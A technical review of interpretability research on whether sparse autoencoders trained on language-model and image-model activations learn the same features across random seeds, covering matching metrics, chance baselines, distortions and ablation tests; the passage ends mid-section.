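# Agreement of sparse autoencoder dictionaries across random seeds, and how L2 penalties and archetypal constraints change it

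## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the idea of a canonical dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can read. It produces a long list of directions in activation space, often tens of thousands, and the hope is that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network works by studying its internal parts. Like most neural networks, an SAE starts from random weights. If researchers train it again and change only the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in a training run), they often get a noticeably different list. Researchers have proposed ways to make the lists agree, but whether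 that would make them correct is a separate question.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because individual neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few of the concepts are present in any one piece of text. If they are right, each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space and can't be identified from any single neuron.

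### What an SAE computes

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, for instance the output of one layer of the language model at one word of a text. An encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

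The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, which makes the code sparse. Entry $i$ belongs to latent $i$, which consists of row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row is the encoder vector, which determines when the latent fires, and the column is the decoder vector, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. If we write $a_i$ for the decoder vector, the decoder is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i a_i$. Each $a_i$ is an atom, and the atoms together are the dictionary. A feature is the concept that a latent supposedly represents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, insist on distinguishing features from latents because two runs can learn the same feature, but each run has its own latents.

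Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, averaged over a large number of activations, while keeping the code sparse.

The dictionary has more atoms than $x$ has entries ($m > d$) because of superposition. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 directions. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions have an expected absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.035, so many directions can fit with little overlap. But when the atoms outnumber the dimensions, infinitely many codes generally reproduce the same $x$ exactly, and only sparsity favours one over another in this setup.

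Two versions of $\sigma$ dominate. A ReLU SAE zeroes the negative entries and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\|z\|_1 .$$

A larger $\lambda_{\text{sparse}}$ gives fewer active latents, but it worsens reconstruction and shrinks every surviving activation towards zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, so its main loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at the same sparsity. Much of the recent work on seeds uses TopK.

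Most training recipes also hold every decoder vector at length one. Without that constraint, an SAE with an L1 penalty could lower its loss without changing its reconstructions, by shrinking the code and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Many recipes use tied initialisation, in which $W_{\text{dec}}$ begins as the transpose of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Each latent then starts out writing the same direction that it detects, though its encoder and decoder vectors can diverge during training. Some latents die, meaning that they stop firing on any input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. With tied initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error, they reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

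### What a seed changes

A seed can affect the outcome by setting the initial weights and the order in which batches of data arrive. Papers that report "results across seeds" do not all vary the same thing. Paulo and Belrose give each run different initial weights but the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed controls both the weights and the choice of data. According to Brzozowski and Chung's *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Fel and colleagues, who proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025, varied the batch order and the encoder's initial weights but started every decoder from the same dictionary. A high agreement score from Fel and colleagues' design is hard to compare with a low one from Paulo and Belrose's, because in the latter the decoder's initial weights differ between runs.

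SAEs sometimes share a starting point simply for convenience. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that earlier researchers' success in using that collection to match features between adjacent layers depended on the shared seed.

Changing the language model's seed is different from changing the SAE's seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with different seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and matched each feature to the most similar one in the other model. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. This result is evidence about whether networks resemble each other. When only the SAE's seed changes, both SAEs are trained on the same model's activations, so any disagreement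 comes from the SAEs.

Some disagreement, however, is only a difference in the order of the latents. Reordering an SAE's latents, with each encoder row moved together with its decoder column, leaves its function and features unchanged. An SAE with $m$ latents has $m!$ such orderings, and nothing in training favors one over another. Latent 12 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 12 in another, so latents must be matched before two runs can be compared.

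Scale is the other difference that doesn't matter. For a positive number $s$, $\text{ReLU}(su) = s\,\text{ReLU}(u)$, so multiplying a latent's encoder vector and bias by $s$ and dividing its decoder vector by $s$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Requiring decoder vectors to have unit norm removes this freedom. In a TopK SAE, scaling up a single latent can push it into the top $k$ in place of another, so only a common factor for all latents is always harmless. Cosine similarity is the natural way to compare atoms because it ignores length and compares only direction.

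### What "canonical" means

If we ignore differences in the order and scale of features, is there a single correct dictionary for the runs to find? Bricken and colleagues conjectured something close to this, an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. A smaller dictionary would, in their view, represent roughly the same things with broader features. They had seen a single feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three as the dictionary grew, including one for digits and another for letters.

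Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, turned the conjecture into a definition that one can test. A set of units is canonical if it is

- unique, with no alternative versions;
- complete, with no feature missing;
- atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones.

They then tested for completeness and for atomicity, mostly on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

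The completeness test, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE predicts the outcome fairly well, with a threshold near 0.7 for GPT-2. Inserting all the latents below that threshold from the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent one reduced the squared error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest atoms in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, about twice the corresponding gap for the larger SAE. This suggests that a small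 dictionary omits some of the information in a larger one rather than summarising all of it coarsely.

The atomicity test addresses whether training a larger SAE is enough to find canonical features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms can represent every combination, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine atoms, one for each combination, so that only one needs to be active. Since training favours sparse codes, the extra atoms may well go to compounds such as "blue square", which add no new information.

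To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and represented the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE, using an average of four meta-latents for each atom. It decomposed the atom for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the explanations of an atom's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the atom's explanation out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that many atoms of a large dictionary are blends of atoms from a small one.

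The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, and "Einstein" may be a unit for the language model even though its direction is close to a sum of others. Still, the two tests together cast doubt on the idea that a dictionary of the right size would be canonical. As the dictionary grows, it gains missing features but also replaces simple atoms with compounds, so no size looks both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they examined only two language models and no very large SAE.

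They gave uniqueness the least attention. In an appendix, they compared SAEs of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter count and a much larger TopK SAE, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that 30% of features were shared across seeds. Comparing seeds tests uniqueness more directly than comparing sizes. An SAE with twice as many latents is solving a different problem, so it can be expected to give a different answer, whereas changing only the seed leaves the problem the same.

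### Agreement, uniqueness and use

Papers on this subject tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the dictionaries from two runs agree. The second, identifiability, is that the objective has one solution, so the data and loss determine the dictionary up to order and scale. The third, which is the one most people care about, is that this solution consists of the features the network uses.

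Two runs can produce matching dictionaries even when many other dictionaries would fit equally well. This happens if they start from the same dictionary and stop before either has moved far. Brzozowski and Chung argue that something like this explains the published results for archetypal SAEs, where the distance between the two decoders is zero before training begins. They therefore use "stability" to mean agreement at the end of training, and "stabilisation" to mean movement towards a common dictionary from different starting points.

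Agreement across seeds also doesn't imply that the network uses the features. If two of the network's features always fire together in the same proportion, the sparsest dictionary uses one atom for their sum. Even if this solution is unique and every run converges on it, it is wrong because the network has two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always co-occur. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by packing atoms densely into the whole space, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

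*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if a sparse dictionary generated the data with a sufficiently varied code, no other dictionary describes the data as efficiently. A dictionary with fewer atoms fails, for instance, even if it can use nearly twice as many active atoms per input. But training may not find the unique best dictionary, because the SAE loss is non-convex and has many local optima, and two runs can settle in different ones.

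Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, accordingly define identifiability in terms of what training delivers. Take two independent runs with encoders $f, f'$ and decoders $D, D'$. In the limit of infinite data there has to be a matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the latents, and possibly flips their signs, such that

$$\|D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\| \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z$$

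for almost every input $x$, with both tolerances small. The condition on the codes is there for a reason. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries there are two encoders with equal reconstruction accuracy that activate different latents on the same input. Two runs could thus have identical dictionaries and still describe the same sentence differently.

They call this kind of identifiability a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts. This seems right, because if there is one true list, two runs that disagree can't both be correct, though two that agree may share a mistake. Bricken and colleagues offered recurrence across models as evidence that features are "real", but conceded that the dictionary-learning process might produce the recurrence itself if it errs in a consistent way. Disagreement between runs doesn't rule out real structure either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues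 (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, show with synthetic data that different runs can recover the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different atoms, so the structure is real even though no individual latent recurs.

Evidence that the model uses a feature has to come from something other than agreement between runs. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) on which the feature is active. When they subtracted the feature from the model's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE was not trained on the model's predictions, so its training did not guarantee this effect.

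The seed hardly matters for a finding like that one, because the feature exists and has its effect whether or not a second run recovers it. The seed does matter for the more ambitious uses of SAEs in AI safety. Paulo and Belrose trace this ambition to earlier writing on interpretability that hoped to enumerate all of a model's features and so to check claims such as that "a model will never lie". Such a check means going through the list and finding nothing that amounts to, say, an intention to deceive, so it presupposes that the list does not depend on the seed. If one run has a latent for some concept and another run has none, anyone who trained only the second would conclude that the concept is absent from the model.

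## How latents from two runs are matched and scored

Nearly all papers on the subject compare latents from two runs by the angle between their decoder vectors. But they pair the latents and summarise the pairs in different ways, so the same two SAEs can look nearly identical under one score and mostly different under another.

### Pairing the latents

Take two SAEs, A and B, that have $m$ latents each and differ only in their seed. The comparison begins by scaling every decoder vector to length one. The cosine similarity between atom $a_i$ of A and atom $b_j$ of B is then their dot product, and the similarities fill an $m \times m$ matrix with entries

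$$C_{ij} = \frac{\langle a_i, b_j\rangle}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|b_j\|_2}.$$

The easiest way to pair the latents is to give each atom of A its nearest neighbour in B, which is the largest entry in its row. The average of these row maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j C_{ij}.$$

Brzozowski and Chung trace this score to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who used it to compare learned dictionaries with known features and with dictionaries of other sizes. Brzozowski and Chung plot the distance $1 - \text{MMCS}$ because it takes little enough compute to calculate repeatedly during training.

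Paulo and Belrose object that several latents of A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. In the extreme case, every atom of A is a near-copy of a single atom of B, and MMCS is close to one even though A has nothing that resembles the rest of B. They prefer Hungarian matching, which gives each latent of A its own partner in B and chooses the partners to make the total similarity as large as possible:

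$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{i,\pi(i)}, \qquad H(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{i,\pi^*(i)}.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all $m!$ ways of pairing the two lists. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Some papers report the distance $1 - H$ instead, so a Hungarian distance of 0.2 means an average matched cosine of 0.8.

A small example shows how the two methods can part ways. Suppose each SAE has three latents, and the cosine matrix, with A's atoms as rows and B's as columns, is

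$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.60 & 0.10\\ 0.90 & 0.50 & 0.20\\ 0.05 & 0.30 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row maxima are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, so MMCS is 0.867, and all three atoms of A have a neighbour above the usual threshold of 0.7. But atoms 1 and 2 of A have the same nearest neighbour, atom 1 of B, and Hungarian matching can assign it to only one of them. Pairing 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3 gives a total of 2.20. The best pairing is 1–2, 2–1 and 3–3, which totals 2.25 even though it leaves out the closest pair in the matrix, 1–1 at 0.95. Its average is 0.75, and only two of its three pairs pass 0.7.

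Two atoms this close to a common neighbour must also be close to each other, with a cosine of at least 0.72. So A has two latents where B has one, and atom 2 of B has no close counterpart in A. Running the comparison from B's side shows this, with column maxima of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.75 that average only 0.767. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average of both directions, which would be 0.817 here.

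Nearest-neighbour matching is enough to check whether run B has a latent similar to a given latent in run A. One-to-one matching is better for testing whether the two runs produced the same list of latents, because it doesn't let duplicate latents in one run match the same latent in the other.

On real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours, and when they switched to Hungarian matching as a check, the two sets of matched features had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the share of matched features barely changed. Most latents get their nearest neighbour as their Hungarian partner. In the exceptions, as in the example above, the nearest neighbour already has another partner. The pairing method therefore can't explain much of the spread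 in published figures, and the rule for what counts as a shared feature can explain more.

### From pairs to a score

Both scores so far use only decoder vectors, but two latents could write the same direction in response to different inputs. Paulo and Belrose guard against this by running Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosines exceed 0.7:

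$$\text{shared} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\Big\{i : \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j,\;\; C^{\text{dec}}_{ij} > 0.7,\;\; C^{\text{enc}}_{ij} > 0.7\Big\}.$$

Suppose the encoder vectors in the example pair 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3, all with high cosines. Then only latent 3 has the same partner under both matchings, so the strict rule counts 33% of features as shared, compared with 67% by Hungarian matching and 100% by nearest neighbours for the same two dictionaries.

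Requiring the two matchings to agree mostly removes pairs with low cosine similarity. For two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the average similarity was 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't.

A threshold turns each pair into a yes or a no. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prefer an average. They argue that SAE papers should routinely report agreement between runs, and propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) for the purpose:

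$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|C_{i,\pi(i)}\big|.$$

PW-MCC is the Hungarian average with absolute values, and despite its name it doesn't use correlations between activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses "MCC" for a different quantity, the average correlation between the codes of matched latents over a set of inputs. That quantity measures whether the two latents fire together, not whether they point the same way, as PW-MCC does.

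Song and colleagues tested whether runs that agree with each other also recover the true dictionary. They generated synthetic data from a known dictionary of 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, with three atoms active in each data point. They then computed GT-MCC, which is the same score as PW-MCC but compares a learned dictionary with the true one. PW-MCC and GT-MCC rose together during training and ended at similar values.

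That test gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were true features. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 features, GT-MCC was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the extra latents, because several latents can match one true feature about equally well and different runs learn different ones. GT-MCC also averages over only the 80 latents matched to true features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. A low PW-MCC therefore doesn't imply that either run missed the true features.

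All of these scores compare two runs. With many runs, one can ask how often a particular feature comes back. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one SAE as an anchor, train $N$ more with other seeds, and estimate for each anchor feature the probability that it reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $b^{(k)}_j$ is atom $j$ of run $k$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Their main experiment used 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2, so $N = 95$ and the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is at most about 0.05. They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which works out to at least 91 reappearances or at most four.

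With a single pair of runs, $\hat{p}_i$ can only be zero or one, so it can't distinguish a feature that appears in half of all runs from one that appears in nearly all of them. Making that distinction takes dozens of training runs, which is one reason most papers use only two to five seeds. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over the anchor's atoms is the share of them that have a match in a typical other run. It is comparable with other nearest-neighbour counts, but not with the strict count of Paulo and Belrose, which would generally be lower for the same SAEs.

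### What two random dictionaries would score

Unrelated dictionaries do not score zero. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, so the best match that an atom finds among $m$ random directions is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

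With $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 512$, this approximation gives about 0.19, slightly above the exact expectation of about 0.18. The result depends on the number of latents only through its logarithm, but it depends strongly on the dimension. In 128 dimensions, the same formula gives 0.39.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the baseline more exactly from the order statistics of random unit vectors. The predictions are within 0.03% of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Liu then reports scores as multiples of this baseline. For a small transformer with $d = 128$, trained on a mod-113 task, TopK SAEs from different seeds end at an MMCS of 0.73. This is only 2.44 times the random value, which implies a baseline of about 0.30. On one layer of the larger Pythia-410M, where $d$ is 1,024, well-trained SAEs reach 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

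In the synthetic experiment of Song and colleagues, a standard SAE, with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, reached a GT-MCC of 0.63, against 0.97 for TopK. The 0.63 may be little better than chance. In 8 dimensions, the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with any given atom, although one-to-one matching lowers that somewhat.

The formula for $H$ implies that the Hungarian average can never exceed MMCS on the same matrix, even for random dictionaries, so a chance level computed for MMCS is too high for the Hungarian average. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore reports each score against its own random baseline. In some runs with a limited training budget, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. The paper also treats comparisons between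 pairs of seeds as dependent, which many papers don't do. Five seeds give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so a confidence interval that assumes ten independent measurements is too narrow.

Counts of pairs above a similarity threshold hardly need a correction for chance, because in 512 dimensions the probability that two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 is smaller than $10^{-70}$. Average similarity does need one, because matched and unmatched latents tend to form two separate groups. If half of the latents have a counterpart at a cosine of 0.95 and the other half are at the chance level of 0.18, the average is about 0.57. A reader might take this for moderate agreement everywhere, although no pair has a cosine near 0.57.

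This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. Trained atoms may be concentrated in part of the space, in which case even unrelated atoms will be closer together than the formula predicts.

### What distorts a score

The threshold of 0.7 has little theory behind it. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from the stitching experiments of Leask and colleagues. It is not very strict, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only 49% of one atom's squared length lies along the other.

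To check how cosine relates to meaning, Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then had a GPT model rate the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine between 0.20 and 0.34 averaged 3.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3. This is good evidence that cosine tracks meaning, but it can't show whether 0.7 is the right cut-off, because the top group spans 0.58 to 1 and holds 83% of all pairs, and each average comes from only 20 pairs.

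Paulo and Belrose give examples of pairs above and below the threshold. In one pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.75, the explanations for both latents concern percent signs. In another, at 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviations of places and institutions in legal citations, and the other responds to punctuation marks. They chose pairs above the threshold in which both latents had good explanations and pairs below it in which only one did, so the contrast is sharper than it would be for random pairs.

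A paper can report several cut-offs instead of relying on one. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, gives the share of matched atoms with cosine similarity above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with the mean and median.

The agreement score also depends on which latents are counted. Suppose two SAEs have 16,384 latents each, 10,000 are alive in both, and 6,000 of those are shared. The agreement is 37% of all latents or 60% of alive ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* calls a latent alive if the cosine between its own encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. In the SAEs it studies, the distribution of that cosine has two well-separated peaks, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. This rule uses only the weights, so a paper that defines dead latents by whether they fire may exclude different ones.

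Dead latents can raise or lower a score. When each run has its own initial weights, a latent that never trained stays near its random starting direction and matches nothing in the other run, which lowers the average. Song and colleagues saw something similar in standard SAEs, where a large group of latents that almost never fire contributed very little to PW-MCC. But if the two runs share an initial decoder, a dead latent that never moved has a perfect match in the other run, which raises the average.

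Liu found that resampling, which reinitialises dead latents during training, produced another artefact. MMCS spiked to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the score of SAEs trained without resampling. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have given a misleadingly high measure of agreement.

Papers also differ on whether a match may have the opposite sign. Song and colleagues use the absolute cosine, as does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, while Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Brzozowski and Chung use the signed cosine. The absolute value comes from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign matters in an SAE whose codes can't be negative, because an atom and its opposite push the reconstruction in opposite directions and can't replace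 each other, yet their absolute cosine is 1. For random directions, allowing both signs is like doubling the number of candidates, which only raises the approximate chance level from 0.195 to 0.202 in the case above.

The most serious distortion arises when activations are not centred on zero. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, atoms built from them also point in roughly that direction, regardless of how they differ. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars are far apart but appear at almost the same point in the sky.

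Nearly all of the apparent similarity between k-means centroids came from an offset shared by the activations. K-means is a clustering method that sorts data points into groups and represents each group by its average, the centroid. For activations from Pythia-160M, subtracting their overall mean lowered the mean cosine between centroids from 0.362 to 0.002. For DINOv2, an image model, it lowered the mean cosine from 0.298 to −0.001.

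A simple model shows what this does to a match. Let each atom be the sum of the mean $\mu$ and an individual part $u_i$ that is perpendicular to $\mu$, and let all the individual parts have the same length $\|u\|$. If the individual parts of two atoms have cosine $s$, the atoms themselves have cosine

$$q + (1-q)\,s, \qquad q = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|u\|^2}.$$

With $q = 0.362$, two atoms whose individual parts are unrelated score 0.362 instead of zero, and a pair whose individual parts have a cosine of only 0.53 scores 0.7. This inflation makes weak matches look better than they are. It is largest for unrelated atoms and falls to zero for identical ones.

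An ordinary SAE's bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ can absorb the mean, leaving the atoms to represent deviations from it. Archetypal SAEs are more exposed to this problem because their atoms have to stay near averages of data points. Subtracting the mean before clustering and training remedies this. Brzozowski and Chung advise against also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because the coordinate axes of a language model's activations are arbitrary.

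### Testing whether matched latents do the same thing

Even an undistorted cosine only compares weights. Two latents with similar weights will probably behave alike, but one can also measure their behaviour directly.

Latents can be compared by when they fire. *Beyond SAEs* scored several methods on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by decoder cosine, by the overlap between the sets of images that activate two matched latents, and by the correlation of the latents' codes. It also repeated the matching using activity over 50,000 images instead of decoder vectors, and the methods ranked in the same order. This gives some support to comparing methods by their average score, but it doesn't show that any particular pair is a good match.

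Substitution is another way to check a match. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which matches features between layers rather than seeds, replaces one feature with the other and measures how well the reconstruction still explains the activations and how well the language model still predicts text.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is the most thorough test across seeds so far. Li tested SAEs on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an image model trained together with text, in three settings that differ in the model, the layer or the number of latents. Each setting had five ReLU SAEs from different seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each one with its Hungarian match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

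For each pair, Li ablated the first latent. This means subtracting its contribution, the code times the decoder vector, from the activations at every position in the image, and then running the remaining layers of the model. The result is a change $\delta$ in the model's output. Li then ablated the matched latent instead, with its own SAE computing its code, and recorded the change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over a set of held-out images:

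$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}.$$

A match with no effect has an error of 1. One that changes the output in exactly the right direction but at half the strength has an error of 0.25, the largest error that still passes.

| Setting (2,560 pairs each) | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
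| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Chance does not explain the passes. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE's decoder stayed random throughout training, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. The percentages depend on the bound. For layer 6 of DINOv2, the share falls to 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and rises to 16.3% with a bound of 0.5.

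In these three settings, every pair that passed the test had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. This supports using both vectors, as the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose does, although Li matched on decoder vectors only. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the test, so a count of shared features can overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

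Decoder cosine alone is much weaker evidence of a match. Li copied each SAE, keeping every decoder vector in place but moving the encoder vectors to other latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs per setting passed.

Stricter thresholds predict the outcome well. On a separate development setting, Li fitted a rule that predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. In the three main settings, the rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. Most of these errors were passing pairs that it had predicted would fail, including 53 of the 304 passing pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2.

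Some algebra explains why the decoder threshold has to be so much higher than 0.7. Compare what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAE sits, before any later layer has acted on it. The error there, defined in the same way as $\epsilon$, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' codes across the inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of those codes. Whatever the value of $r$, this can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires $c\rho \ge 0.87$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails at this layer even if the two latents fire on exactly the same inputs with exactly the same strength.

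This error also predicts whether a pair will pass better than the two cosines do. Predicting a pass whenever the error at the layer is at most 0.25 was wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. Although Li added this rule after seeing the first results, it kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of latents. In layer 6 of DINOv2, applying it adds 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. The rule can still be wrong, because later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, measured on images that were not used to select the pair.

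For the latents in these SAEs, feature splitting explains at most a small part of why pairs fail. If the second SAE splits a feature among several latents, no single one of them can replace it. Li tested for this by replacing the match with up to eight latents, and also with the best weighted combination of all latents in the second SAE. Even the weighted combination added only 41 to 62 passes per setting.

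Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and those for layer 6 of DINOv2 had 552 active latents per position, far more than a typical TopK SAE has. No one yet knows whether language models would give similar shares.

A feature that passes such a test may still not matter for a particular behaviour. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on the activations of two models, in this case Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The features that seemed specific to the fine-tuned version recurred across seeds. But when they ablated these features in 100 paired trials, they could not detect an effect on the mathematical task beyond that of random ablations of the same size. A sample of 100 could have missed a small effect.

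## How much dictionaries differ between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (preprint January 2025, published at ICLR 2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. In their main experiment, two such SAEs shared 42% of their features by their strict count. These were TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP (feedforward block) of Pythia-160M. Every run read the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, taken from the Pile, the public dataset that Pythia was also trained on.

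Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and a large group almost never does. A power law with a constant added fits the decline in unmatched latents significantly better than one without, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs were trained, although this extrapolates from nine runs.

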